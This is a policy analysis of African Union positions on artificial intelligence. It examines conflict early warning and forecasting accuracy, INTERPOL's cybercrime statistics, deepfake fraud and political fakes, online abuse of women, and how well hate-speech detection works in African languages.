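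Some governments share the worry about weapons. In March 2025 The Gambia's foreign minister, Mamadou Tangara, called for regulation to prevent the misuse of AI for security and military purposes, according to The Gambia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Youssouf named autonomous weapons as a threat at the same session. Algeria has gone furthest, with its ambassador, Amar Bendjama, urging the UN Security Council to support a binding framework on military AI in line with the UN Charter and human rights law, according to AL24 News' *Algeria Urges Binding Framework to Prevent Misuse of Military AI*. So at least one government represented at the April meeting had asked elsewhere for much stronger language than the ministers adopted.

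The April communiqué did not address women. Whitehead reports in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women…* (2026) that the AU has since asked states to cover AI threats and online abuse of women in their national plans on women, peace and security.

### Whether the Council moved from optimism to realism

Amani Africa argues that the Council began in June 2024 with "techno-optimism", an enthusiastic faith in what AI could do, and started to take a more realistic view in April 2026. The two communiqués support only part of this account.

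| Subject | June 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Promote AI-driven systems | Add AI tools progressively, within capacity constraints |
| False information | Fight it with AI tools and address the risks of AI-generated falsehoods | Concern, but no task |
| Military AI | Develop frameworks for its responsible use; propose options for governing it | Concern about "potential weaponization"; support for rules that keep humans in control |
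| Human rights law | Two references | No reference by name |
| Foreign technology | Equal access to AI products and services | African control, data localization, disclosure of source code |

Amani Africa's main evidence of optimism is a passage in the preamble to the 2024 text, where the African Union Peace and Security Council acknowledged "the potential" of AI to contribute to peace, security and democracy. Amani Africa describes this as an enthusiastic "expectation", a stronger word than "potential". The ambassadors also wrote of "managing associated risks and harm" in the first numbered paragraph. They instructed the AU's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace to prepare a separate Common African Position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict. The ministers did not ask about that document in April 2026.

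Amani Africa's own preview, published the day before the April meeting, also fits badly with the later thesis. It said the 2024 session had "most notably" recognized the risks of AI developing rapidly without regulation.

The Council became more realistic about what the Commission can do. In 2024 the ambassadors asked the Commission to "mainstream" AI in all peace processes, a huge task for an organization that had not yet set up its expert group. The 2026 request on early warning is more modest. But the 2024 text is firmer on weapons and human rights. The clearest change is that in 2024 the Council wanted developing countries to have equal access to foreign technology, and by 2026 it wanted Africa to control its own.

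### Where the positions meet and where they part

All four positions favour a common African voice, more African capacity and respect for international law. Gedion called for collective action, Bourita wanted shared terms for dealing with platforms, Ouadah wanted a continental framework, and Dersso and Habu want an AU-wide framework. Occasions to speak together already exist, including meetings with the European Union and the annual AI for Africa conference. AI governance was one of four subjects when the Council met its EU counterpart in Addis Ababa in November 2026, according to allAfrica (2026).

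It is less clear what African negotiators should ask for. They could press for cheaper access to foreign models, for the models' source code or for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and might have to give up one to get another. Agreement on capacity is stronger, because trained people are useful under any of these positions, whether they run a forecasting model or audit a police force's cameras. Agreement on international law is the weakest, because it lasts only until someone asks what the law forbids a particular government to do.

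Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

Gedion and Hirut's argument depends on AI improving early warning. If analysts learn little from forecasting models that they did not already know, or if the AU does not act on warnings, the money would be better spent elsewhere. Someone could also accept that a system gives good warnings and still object to the surveillance it requires.

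Bourita's priorities make sense if manipulated content is already doing serious harm in Africa and AI is making that harm noticeably worse. If ordinary rumours and crudely edited photographs cause most of the harm, tools that detect AI fakes will miss most of the problem. Gedion's warning about terrorist and criminal networks also depends on the size of the threat, because evidence that some of them use AI doesn't show that AI has made them more dangerous.

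**Can African states control the AI they depend on?** The ministers asked for sovereignty over the whole AI ecosystem. If governments cannot afford that, they will have to choose which parts matter most. Keeping sensitive data at home would cost much less than manufacturing chips, and writing common rules for suppliers may cost even less.

Amani Africa's proposals on weapons and surveillance would require governments to restrict their own armies and police. Algeria's call for a binding agreement on military AI suggests that some governments would consider this, at least if their rivals had to sign too. Limits on domestic surveillance are harder to accept, because a government would give up some power over its own citizens and get no concession from a rival in return.

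## Whether AI can improve early warning of conflict

Gedion and Hirut both expected AI to strengthen early warning. The AU has had an early-warning system for well over a decade, but a reorganization in 2021 left it without a dedicated unit. The Commission is still trying to repair this system, to which it would add the tools that the ministers requested in paragraph 11.

### How the Continental Early Warning System works

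Article 12 of the Council's protocol created the Continental Early Warning System (CEWS) to help the AU anticipate and prevent conflicts. Government experts met in South Africa in December 2006 to agree on how to build it. The AU's *Framework for the operationalization of the Continental Early Warning System* lists four parts of the work: collecting data, analysing it with a set of indicators, reporting to decision-makers, and coordinating with regional economic communities such as ECOWAS in West Africa and IGAD in the Horn of Africa.

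CEWS collects only open-source material and leaves secret intelligence to a separate committee of African security services. *The African Union's Early Warning System* (Engel, 2022) describes its main tools. The Africa Media Monitor, which the AU developed with an EU research centre, archives thousands of online news reports every ten minutes. A second program gathers incident reports from AU field missions on standard forms, and a third looks for trends in the news. Staff in the AU's Situation Room then decide which items are important enough to pass on, according to International IDEA's *The role of technology for risk management in Africa*.

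The indicators cover political, economic, social, military and humanitarian conditions, and give analysts a baseline for spotting changes in each country. CEWS also has an algorithm called Africa Prospects, which estimates a country's vulnerability to conflict as a probability. The AU had this forecasting tool years before the ministers asked for predictive analytics, though Engel notes that it was the only one in CEWS.

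Analysts next consider what might aggravate, trigger or restrain violence. They are supposed to write three scenarios, in which the situation stays the same, improves or gets as bad as it plausibly could, and recommend a response to each. Their products range from daily news summaries to long early-warning reports. These go mainly to the chairperson of the Commission, who passes them to the Council. In 2013 the Council decided to review peace and security on the continent at least every six months, partly on the basis of CEWS updates. By 2022 it had held two meetings explicitly for that purpose.

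IGAD and ECOWAS set up their own warning systems in 2002 and 2003, before CEWS existed. Four other blocs have systems, but the Arab Maghreb Union and the Community of Sahel-Saharan States had none when Engel wrote. CEWS shares an online portal with the regional systems. Their staff met every three months, and later every six, but stopped meeting during the Covid-19 pandemic.

In 2021 the AU merged its political and security departments, and the consultants who drew the new organization chart left CEWS out. Its work passed to three regional desks of five analysts each, or fifteen people for 55 states. Engel found that the analysts spent most of their time on current conflicts and that the scenario-writing had stopped. The Institute for Security Studies' *Should the old Continental Early Warning System be restored?* reports that the head of the old unit had been responsible for getting warnings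 to the right people, whereas the desk officers report to a director who has many other programmes to run.

The change also affected what the Council hears about. Amani Africa's *Briefing on the early warning system and its role in mapping risks* (2025) points out that the Council's early-warning sessions have since relied on the AU's intelligence, counter-terrorism and police bodies. The sessions tend to concentrate on threats that security services deal with. They give little attention to fighting between communities, although it accounts for most African conflicts in which no government is a party.

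### What the Kigali roadmap would add

The Commission held a review of CEWS in Kigali, Rwanda, from 26 to 29 November 2025. Bebington's *ACCORD attends AU CEWS Strategic Assessment and Review Meeting* lists regional blocs, AU bodies, CEWS staff and civil society groups as participants. They examined the system's mandate, its place in the Commission, its tools and sources, and how to make better use of its reports. Amani Africa adds that the meeting adopted a roadmap, shared by the AU and the regional blocs, for integrating AI into early warning. Bebington does not mention AI, so it may have been a fairly small part of a meeting about repairing the system.

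The roadmap's most useful feature is probably that it is joint. If ECOWAS, IGAD and the AU record incidents in the same way, one model can learn from all their records. Their forecasts may be impossible to compare if each buys its own software. The regional blocs also have information that the AU lacks. ECOWAS says in the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Interview* that it has moved from monitoring to scenario-based forecasting, and that its national centres work with local partners to gather information from communities.

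Funding is a more immediate problem. Less than three weeks after the workshop, the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1320 (2025)* stressed the "urgent need for more technical and financial support" for CEWS. It mentioned neither AI nor the roadmap. New software would still require staff to check the alerts.

### How researchers build and test a forecast

A conflict forecast starts with a record of past violence. Two of the main sources are the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Both record when and where violence happened and roughly how many people died.

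Researchers divide the record into units, such as a single month in one country or one small square of the map. To each unit they attach predictors, which are facts known beforehand that might help forecast violence, such as recent deaths nearby, population or rainfall. They then train a model on earlier months, using software to find the combinations of predictors that tended to precede violence. Finally, they test the model on later months that were not used in training.

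A forecasting model's score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. One common baseline predicts that next month will be like this month. A model that can't beat it adds nothing to what people already know from the news.

VIEWS, a forecasting project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, organized one of the most demanding tests, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen teams entered 24 models to forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had data only up to April 2024 and filed their forecasts before the period began, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome. Teams could forecast for countries worldwide or for a grid of Africa and the Middle East, with squares about 55 km across near the equator. The organizers supplied about 100 predictors for each version.

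No deaths occur in 87% of the country units and 99% of the grid-square units, so a model can usually be right by predicting no deaths anywhere. The organizers therefore asked for a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities instead of a single number. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two people will probably die. It could also mean a 99% chance that nobody will die and a 1% chance that 120 people will, which ought to worry an envoy much more.

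The previous VIEWS contest asked teams to forecast changes in the number of deaths. Some complex models did well, but on common measures of accuracy most entries scored worse than a baseline that always predicted no change.

### New conflicts are harder to predict than continuing ones

Wars tend to persist, so recent deaths are a good guide to where people will die next month. Outbreaks in peaceful places are much harder to predict. Hegre and colleagues report that even very sophisticated models tended to miss them in the earlier contest. One of the newer entries uses only each country's own past death counts, so it cannot predict an outbreak.

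*The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains why better software alone may not fix this. Researchers usually train a model to minimize its average error. Outbreaks are so rare that a model which predicts one will usually be wrong, and its occasional successes do not make up for the errors, so in quiet areas it scores best by predicting zero deaths. The paper's own model can anticipate fighting in a quiet square inside an active conflict zone, but not in a region without recent conflict. The paper suggests giving models a large reward for predicting new conflicts, which would probably mean accepting more false alarms.

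More background data may not help much either. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) used widely available indicators to sort conflicts into types, and found that the types did not predict how large a conflict would become. This finding is about size rather than outbreaks, but it gives reason to doubt that adding another economic or social dataset will make forecasts more accurate.

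Forecasts are therefore most reliable where the AU needs them least, in countries such as Somalia that it already knows are at risk of further violence. The VIEWS contest also covered only conflicts involving a state, so even a perfect entry would not have predicted clashes between farmers and herders, one of the subjects the AU's current briefings neglect.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about politics, so a short-staffed office might ask a chatbot where violence will rise next. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on 22 countries, nine of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The models had to predict whether deaths over the next 30 days would be more than 30% above their recent level. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases.

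Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations that were predicted. A perfect forecaster scores 1.

| Method | Information supplied | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | None | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical method | Eleven measures of recent violence, without the country's name | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
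| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | Country, dates and three earlier monthly counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | Country, dates and three earlier monthly counts | 0.168 |

Nemkova's country results imply that Llama predicted escalation in 265 of the 270 African cases and was right in 73. GPT-4o missed all eleven escalations in Ethiopia and six of the seven in Somalia. Adding event counts made both models worse overall, and neither then predicted any of the seven escalations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

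The comparison is unfair to the language models. The regression had figures for the latest 30 days, including deaths, while the language models had either no recent data or older counts of events without deaths, so some of the gap must come from the inputs. Both language models also date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these scores should not settle whether a language model can forecast conflict. They do suggest that the Commission should check whether a new system beats a simple regression on African data before paying for it.

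The regression was not very good either. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per conflict event, five of them African, its alarms were right 29% of the time. Picking cases at random would have been right about 25% of the time, the share of all cases there in which violence escalated.

Language models look more promising at the start of the process, where analysts have too much to read. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tests whether they can classify reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. It compares four small general-purpose models with two that the researchers adapted using 81,104 African events from ACLED. Models of this size can run on an organization's own computers, which matters if the reports are sensitive. But classification also involves political judgment. A government may call a killing a counter-terrorism operation when witnesses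 call it an attack on civilians, and the software has to put it in one category or the other.

### Missing records and missing languages

All of these methods depend on somebody reporting the violence. ACLED draws on news reports, aid groups and governments, and it records fewer events where journalists have little access. A zero in the data can mean that a district was peaceful or that nobody was there to report an attack. A model trained on such records may learn to treat any district without reported attacks as peaceful.

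Nemkova also measured how unevenly the English-language press covers conflict. From 2020 to early 2026, there were about 64 articles for each recorded conflict event in Israel, four in Ukraine and one in South Sudan. The count leaves out most reporting in languages such as Hausa, Bambara and Tigrinya. A system that processes mainly English text may therefore miss much of what people in northern Nigeria or Mali know about a local dispute.

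AI could help with the language problem. A model that reads Hausa well could bring local radio transcripts and news sites into CEWS. But it can't identify an attack that nobody recorded. To learn about those attacks, the AU would need more people on the ground, like the local partners who report to the ECOWAS centres.

### What a false alarm means for an envoy

A model's error rates can look good even when most of its alarms are false. In an invented example, violence breaks out in 20 of 1,000 district-months, each meaning one district in one month. A model that catches 80% of the outbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the quiet district-months would raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

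| Invented example | Turned violent | Stayed quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are right, or about one in four. Quiet cases outnumber violent ones 49 to 1, so even the model's low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The model is right in 947 cases overall. Always predicting peace would be right in 980 but would miss every violent case.

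The model would still help an envoy decide where to go. A district chosen at random has a 2% chance of turning violent. The chance is about 25% if the model raises an alarm for that district and below half a percent if it doesn't. A 25% risk justifies phoning local mediators, asking the regional bloc what it knows, and perhaps making a visit, but not sending troops or publicly accusing a government of letting a district slide into war.

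The envoy and whoever pays for the trips also have to expect three out of four alarms to be false. Success is hard to measure because a visit that prevents violence looks just like a false alarm in the data. In both cases, the model flagged the district, the envoy went, and nothing happened. The four outbreaks the model missed may do the most damage to its reputation. Assuming that it catches 80% of outbreaks is also generous, given how badly real models have done at predicting outbreaks in peaceful places.

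### Warnings that did not lead to action

Better forecasts won't prevent much conflict if the AU does not act on the warnings it already has. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can early warning finally drive preventive action in Africa* gives four examples of warnings from the African Peer Review Mechanism, an AU body that reviews how countries are governed, with their governments' consent. According to its chief executive, Marie-Antoinette Rose-Quatre, its reviews identified the risk of xenophobic violence in South Africa in 2007 and the tensions behind the Tigray war in 2011, nine years before it began. They also flagged the risk of electoral violence in Mozambique in 2019 and an imbalance between soldiers and civilians in Sudan in 2020, three years before Sudan's army and a rival force went to war. The institute concludes that such risks are often diagnosed early but not acted on in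 time.

These cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Rose-Quatre was defending the usefulness of her own organization, and successful warnings are easy to pick out afterwards. A mediator also can't tell from a warning nine years ahead when to go. Tigray could also be used to argue for forecasting, since a forecast for a particular month might have been easier to act on.

A lack of information does not easily explain why the Council's April 2026 statement on genocide left out Sudan, because South Africa's delegate had raised the war at the session. A forecast would not have fixed that omission. The same statement called for stronger early warning, a call that Amani Africa judged to be "nothing more than performative".

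In September 2025, the heads of state on the AU Peace and Security Council deplored a "persistent culture of denialism" about credible warnings among the governments and regional blocs concerned, according to the Council's *Communiqué PSC/HoSG/COMM.1303 (2025)*. They asked the Commission to develop a way of dealing with this denialism.

The Institute for Security Studies credits the AU's Continental Early Warning System with timely reports that informed AU interventions in Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2015. Both countries were already in crisis when the AU intervened, so these cases show that good information can guide a response, but not that the AU will act before a crisis starts.

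### Whether better forecasts would make action easier

The main reply to this objection is that earlier and more precise forecasts make action less expensive, and that governments are more likely to act when it costs less. The heads of state called preventive diplomacy the "most viable and inexpensive approach" to keeping the peace. A phone call or a visit may be enough before fighting starts, but once it has started, the options include peacekeepers, whom the AU struggles to pay for.

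In the invented example, an envoy who visited districts at random would make about 50 trips for each district about to turn violent. Following the model's alarms would cut this to about four. A more precise model, which caught the same 16 outbreaks but wrongly flagged only 1% of the quiet cases, would cut it to below two. This would be a large gain for the AU, which has few envoys and is short of people for prevention. The Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report* (2026) says that the AU's peace operations division is now bigger than its entire directorate for governance and conflict prevention.

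So the reply works where the AU fails to act because it has too few people or doesn't know where to send them, but not where a government refuses the visit or Council members would rather not discuss a fellow member's war. Sudan and the complaint about denialism suggest that the political obstacle is often the bigger one.

The AU is now trying to tie warnings to decisions. In August 2026 the Council validated a "Trigger Model", subject to members' amendments and further work before its launch. Amani Africa's *Coordination between AUCTC-APRM-CISSA-AFRIPOL on Continental Early Warning Systems* (2026) says the proposed model would set triggers, thresholds and response options for emerging risks. The Institute for Security Studies has pointed out that nothing obliges the Council to consider the peer reviews or to respond within a fixed time, a weakness the model could help address.

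False alarms affect where the thresholds should be set. If a 25% risk automatically led to a public Council session on a country, three out of four sessions would concern violence that never happened, and governments would soon want the system switched off. If it led only to a confidential call and a request for more information, the false alarms would be tolerable. Heavier measures would need stronger evidence, including the judgment of people who know the district.

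### Governments that do not want a warning

A government has reasons to dislike even an accurate warning, which can frighten investors, give the opposition an argument, and may lead outsiders to interfere. Some of the governments concerned also help run the early-warning system. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Somalia were among the conflict-affected countries in Nemkova's test, and all four sat on the Council when its ministers asked for AI in early warning.

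The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1364 (2026)*, which validated the Trigger Model, also approved the prototype of a continental risk-mapping tool. The Council tried to reassure governments by promising that the tool would not be an "external monitoring or punitive instrument" and telling the Commission to consult them continuously to "dispel any perceptions of external oversight".

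These promises may be necessary, because the AU depends on governments for access and some of its data. But the communiqué calls for member states to participate fully in all aspects of the tools, as well as for independent analysis. A government that helps choose the indicators could press for ones that make it look safe. This could damage a forecast more than a poor algorithm would, and outsiders would find it harder to detect.

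Governments can choose whether to take part in the AU's existing country assessments, which CEWS developed to find the long-term causes of conflict in a country and agree on remedies with its government. Engel records that Ghana volunteered first and completed its assessment in 2018, but nobody drafted the detailed plan that was supposed to follow. Côte d'Ivoire expressed interest in 2020 and Zambia began the process in 2021. Like Ghana, neither country was at war.

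## How AI is used for disinformation, crime and terrorism in Africa

Bourita wanted the Council to deal first with manipulated information, and Gedion warned that criminals and terrorists would misuse AI. Online fraud, false rumours and hate speech already do a lot of harm in Africa, but much of it doesn't involve AI. People don't need AI to talk a phone company into reassigning a victim's number or to put a false caption on an old photograph. How urgent these threats are for a meeting on AI depends on how much AI adds to them. The most detailed figures are about crime, and the most widely publicized of them is misleading.

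### INTERPOL's figure of 55%

On 3 August 2026 INTERPOL (2026), the international police organization, announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The figure comes from a survey in INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2025. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries, and 36 answered. Asked how often they saw AI in cybercrime cases, 47% of those countries chose "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". INTERPOL added these two shares of countries and presented the total as a share of cases.

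The percentages are almost certainly shares of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and three of 36 is 8%. That would mean twenty countries had seen criminals use AI at least occasionally, three of them often. Those twenty countries could have given the same answers if AI had appeared in only one in fifty cases in each country.

The survey has other limits. Response rates ranged from 94% in West Africa to 56% in East Africa. INTERPOL divides the continent into Central, East, Southern and West Africa, with no northern region, so the figures probably leave out Morocco and Algeria. Respondents may also misjudge whether a case involved AI. INTERPOL reports that only 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced expertise in AI and that most front-line officers have no training in recognizing AI-made material. Some officers will undercount cases because they can't tell a cloned voice from a real one,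 and others may overcount because they have read a lot about deepfakes.

INTERPOL compared the answers with data from private companies, including the security firms Fortinet and TrendAI. Such firms sell protection against the threats they count, and their figures mostly cover what their own products detect. South Africa accounted for 92% of TrendAI's African detections of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some of that share probably reflects how many South African organizations use TrendAI's products.

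The figures for losses are also weak evidence about AI. INTERPOL reports that losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000, and names AI-assisted scams among the main causes. But the average loss per victim hardly changed, at about $5,500 in both years. Total losses rose because there were more victims, or because the police found more of them. In 2025 an INTERPOL operation broke up a network in Zambia that had allegedly taken $300 million from 60,000 people. If the 2025 totals include that network, it accounts for the entire increase, and INTERPOL does not mention AI in its description of the case.

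### Frauds with and without AI

INTERPOL's individual cases are more useful than its totals, because they show what the criminals did.

| Case | Reported harm | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a Ugandan public figure promoting an investment scheme | More than $2 million lost | The video was a deepfake |
| SIM-swap fraud in Kenya, 2025 | 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards, about $3.8 million taken | None reported |
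| Ransomware attack on Nigeria's customs service, August 2025 | About $18 million in storage fees | None reported |
| Breach at Namibia's national telecoms provider, December 2024 | 500,000 records exposed | None reported; INTERPOL blames an unsecured administrative page |
| Attempted theft from a petroleum company in Senegal | $7.9 million, stopped when the authorities froze the account | None reported in this case |

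The Ugandan case is the clearest example of a crime that used AI. The fraudsters used a fabricated video to exploit a well-known person's credibility. Others used fake videos of national leaders to promote two bogus trading platforms, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX. Swindlers were forging endorsements long before deepfakes, and nobody knows how many victims would have invested without the videos. But a video is more convincing than a forged letter, and it has become cheap to make.

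Criminals also use AI to create false identities that combine real personal data with invented details. They use these identities to open bank accounts, take out loans and register SIM cards. INTERPOL saw more of them in Central Africa during 2025. It also reports that criminals use AI to imitate a particular executive's writing style in e-mails asking the finance department to change a supplier's payment details. Both uses are plausible and probably growing, though INTERPOL gives no count of either.

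The most common frauds are simpler. In the survey, 97% of responding countries reported mobile money fraud. In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, receives the victim's security codes and empties the account. Tanzania reported a 19% fall in attempted mobile fraud after it enforced SIM registration more strictly. This enforcement probably protected ordinary users more than any AI detector would have.

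INTERPOL sometimes gives AI a larger role than its own evidence supports. It calls PromptLock, a program that uses a language model to write its own malicious code, an "emerging strain" of ransomware, but later acknowledges that academics built it as a concept. INTERPOL also puts 600,000 detections of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) under a heading about AI-powered attacks, though most were mass e-mails sent through a network of hijacked computers. Senders of such e-mails don't need deepfakes and may not have any images.

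### Political fakes and their effects

The reported deepfakes in Nigeria and Sudan impersonated politicians, but not all AI-made propaganda does. In 2025, AI-made songs and videos praising Ibrahim Traoré, the army officer who took power in Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022, spread widely on social media across Africa. Some of the audience must have known the clips were artificial and enjoyed them anyway.

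The effect of political fakes is harder to assess than that of frauds. Someone who sends money to a bogus trading platform has shown that they believed the video promoting it, but a view count doesn't show whether people who watched a fake speech believed it, laughed at it or forwarded it as a warning. Even those who believed it may already have supported the politician it flatters. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not see the fake, which is difficult in an election and close to impossible in a war.

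Disinformation can be serious even without AI. In 2025, hackers took over government-linked social media accounts in Tanzania before the national election, and INTERPOL reports that coordinated disinformation followed. INTERPOL does not mention AI. A false statement from a real government account is likely to be more credible than a deepfake from an unknown one, and software that detects AI-made video would not catch it. Better account security might have prevented the takeover.

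Experiments can test whether a chatbot changes people's minds by arguing with them, but that does not closely resemble the disinformation that worried Bourita. A person who receives a fake recording on WhatsApp spends perhaps thirty seconds on it and doesn't converse with a machine. The recording makes a false claim, such as that a general has fled or that a neighbouring community has killed someone, and leaves the listener to draw a conclusion instead of arguing for one.

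For the same reason, experiments done outside Africa can't settle how dangerous such a recording would be in a tense district in Ethiopia or Nigeria. They measure average opinion, usually among people who are safe at home. But a fake recording could cause violence by convincing two hundred armed young men that an attack is coming, even if everyone else ignores it. A small average effect would therefore be reassuring about elections, except very close ones, but much less reassuring about communal violence.

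Fakes also do damage even when nobody believes them, because they make genuine recordings easier to deny. A commander whose troops film themselves committing a massacre can say the footage is AI-made. This may be the more serious problem for the Council, which has trouble discussing atrocities in Sudan.

### Armed groups

Youssouf's statement that extremist groups already use AI is credible. In 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated propaganda bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders, and the group has branches in Nigeria, the Sahel and Somalia. The tools are cheap and useful to an organization that already produces videos.

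Even if supporters abroad use AI, fighters in Borno or central Mali may not, and groups that do use it may gain little. Generative AI is most helpful to propagandists who lack skilled help, such as a translator, a presenter or a film editor. Groups that recruit in Hausa, Somali or Fulfulde already have native speakers. Many of their recruits join because of local grievances, money or the need for protection, and may never have seen these groups' videos. AI could matter more for reaching sympathizers and donors abroad in languages their members don't speak.

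Evidence that AI had made an armed group more dangerous would be recruits saying that AI-generated material drew them in, money the group raised through AI-assisted fraud, or an attack it could not have planned without AI. Fraud seems the most likely of these, since an armed group could run the same investment scams as any other criminal network. Armed drones are a separate and more direct danger.

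### Abuse of women

AI's effect on image-based abuse is much clearer. An abuser who wanted to humiliate a woman with intimate pictures once had to obtain real ones or edit a photograph skilfully. INTERPOL reports that AI tools can now produce realistic explicit images from a single ordinary photograph. This exposes any woman with a public profile, including politicians and mediators, who can't avoid being photographed.

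*African Union Convention on Ending Violence Against Women and Girls (2025)* (2026), an analysis by the freedom-of-expression organization ARTICLE 19, describes several forms of online abuse, including deepfakes, cyber-bullying, surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and sharing intimate images without consent. These can precede or accompany physical violence. Most of these forms don't require AI, so a policy aimed only at deepfakes would miss most of the abuse.

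The Council took up the subject at its 1334th session, on 9 March 2026, with Eswatini in the chair. According to the African Union's *Peace Dividends Newsletter* (2026), this was the year's open session on Women, Peace and Security, an agenda that dates from a 2000 UN Security Council resolution and is meant to protect women in conflict and give them a larger part in making peace. In its communiqué, the Council expressed concern that online harassment and false information damage women's reputations and safety and keep them out of government and peace talks.

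It was also more specific than the ministers would be in April. The Council condemned sexual violence through digital platforms and encouraged states to ratify the AU's convention on violence against women. It urged them to add AI-driven disinformation, deepfakes and online abuse to their national action plans for carrying out the Women, Peace and Security agenda, and suggested the AU Peace Fund as one source of money. The tracking system it wanted in the Continental Early Warning System would cover threats from "both state and non-state actors", so the AU would have to report on governments too.

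On 1 November 2026, Whitehead reported that the AU had called for national plans to cover these threats. This later call largely repeats the Council's March request, so it is best read as a reminder. allAfrica's *AU Commission Concludes High-Level Workshop to Reinvigorate Women, Peace and Security Monitoring* describes an earlier workshop on the framework that the AU uses to monitor the women, peace and security agenda. Unless that framework measures digital violence, a government could report success just by adding a paragraph on deepfakes to its plan.

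A plan also does little for a woman if the police can't or won't take her complaint. APC's *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Africa*, an account of a 2026 workshop held by a network of digital rights groups, criticizes regulators, judges and lawyers for failing to set up safe ways to report online violence. Victims instead face procedures that favor a "perfect" victim. INTERPOL adds that some countries' laws do not cover making deepfakes, and that most police agencies have no specialized unit for digital sexual abuse. A national plan could help by making a body responsible for fixing each of these problems and giving it a budget.

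The Council has held 28 sessions on women, peace and security, but Amani Africa's *Women, Peace and Security* calls its advances "ad hoc and inconsistent".

### How well software recognizes hate speech in African languages

The language used partly determines how well Bourita's proposed hate-speech detectors could work. The same is true of the automated disinformation detection that the Council requested in April 2025 for the early-warning system's cyber units.

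*AfriHate* (2025) is one of the best tests of how well AI models identify hate speech in African languages. It collected text in 15 languages, had native speakers label each item as hate speech, abusive or neutral, and tested how well models reproduced those labels. The score is the average F1 across the three labels, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a model can't do well by calling everything neutral. Random guessing would score about 33 at most.

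The best model, which the researchers had adapted to the task with labelled examples, averaged 78. GPT-4o averaged 62 without examples and 71 with twenty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so they might well score higher. Examples helped a great deal, and that finding is more durable than the scores. An organization that can pay native speakers to label posts may gain more from that than from buying a larger model.

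Averages hide large differences between languages. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) used the same data to test a smaller model before and after further training on social media text.

| Language | Main countries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Tanzania, Kenya | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| Hausa | Nigeria, Niger | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Amharic | Ethiopia | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria, Benin | 53.4 | 77.9 |
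| Oromo | Ethiopia, Kenya | 67.2 | 74.1 |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopia, Eritrea | 50.2 | 55.9 |
| Somali | Somalia, Ethiopia, Kenya | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| Algerian Arabic | Algeria | 43.4 | 46.0 |

The extra training raised the model's Yoruba score by more than 24 points but did not improve its Somali score. The model is weak in Tigrinya and Somali, two of the languages in which the AU would most need it. Tigrinya is the main language of Tigray, where a war began in 2020, and Somalia has been at war for decades. The data set also has no Bambara, Fulfulde or Sudanese Arabic, so these scores don't show how well a detector would work in much of Mali or Sudan.

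Finding hate speech is only part of what the Council requested. A hate-speech classifier rates the tone of individual posts, so it would miss a calm, well-written lie about a massacre. To recognize a disinformation campaign made up of such posts, an analyst needs to know what happened and whether the accounts are working together. Detecting hate speech and detecting disinformation overlap when a campaign uses ethnic insults.

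Even a good detector would flag many harmless posts, for the same reason that conflict forecasts raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million posts are hateful, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 8,000 hateful posts and 49,500 harmless ones. That is still useful if people review the flagged posts, but deleting them or referring their authors to the police without that check would do a great deal of harm.

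### Monitoring and government critics

Some of the harm would be deliberate. A government that can search for ethnic incitement can also search for criticism of the president, and during an election it may not distinguish much between them. Tanzania's response to the hacking of particular accounts in 2025 shows how far a government may go. The authorities blocked access to X, the social media platform, according to a news report that INTERPOL cites. The block came a few months before an election and affected everyone who used X in Tanzania, including the government's opponents.

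Such monitoring would be somewhat safer with the AU than with a national police force, because the AU has no officers who could arrest a critic, but it works closely with people who can. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1364th meeting of the PSC* (2026) records an August session on how the AU's counter-terrorism, intelligence and police bodies should coordinate on early warning. If the cyber units gave those bodies a list of flagged accounts, national security services could have it soon afterwards.

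Analysts don't need such a list for early warning. They can tell whether incitement against a group is rising in a region from the number of posts by place, language and theme, along with some examples with the names removed. The Commission could design the cyber units to keep only this information, and let outside researchers check a sample for political bias. This would make the system less useful to the police, who need names when they investigate a fraud or a death threat. Police can request names from the platforms case by case under national law, although INTERPOL reports that many forces lack a clear legal channel for this.

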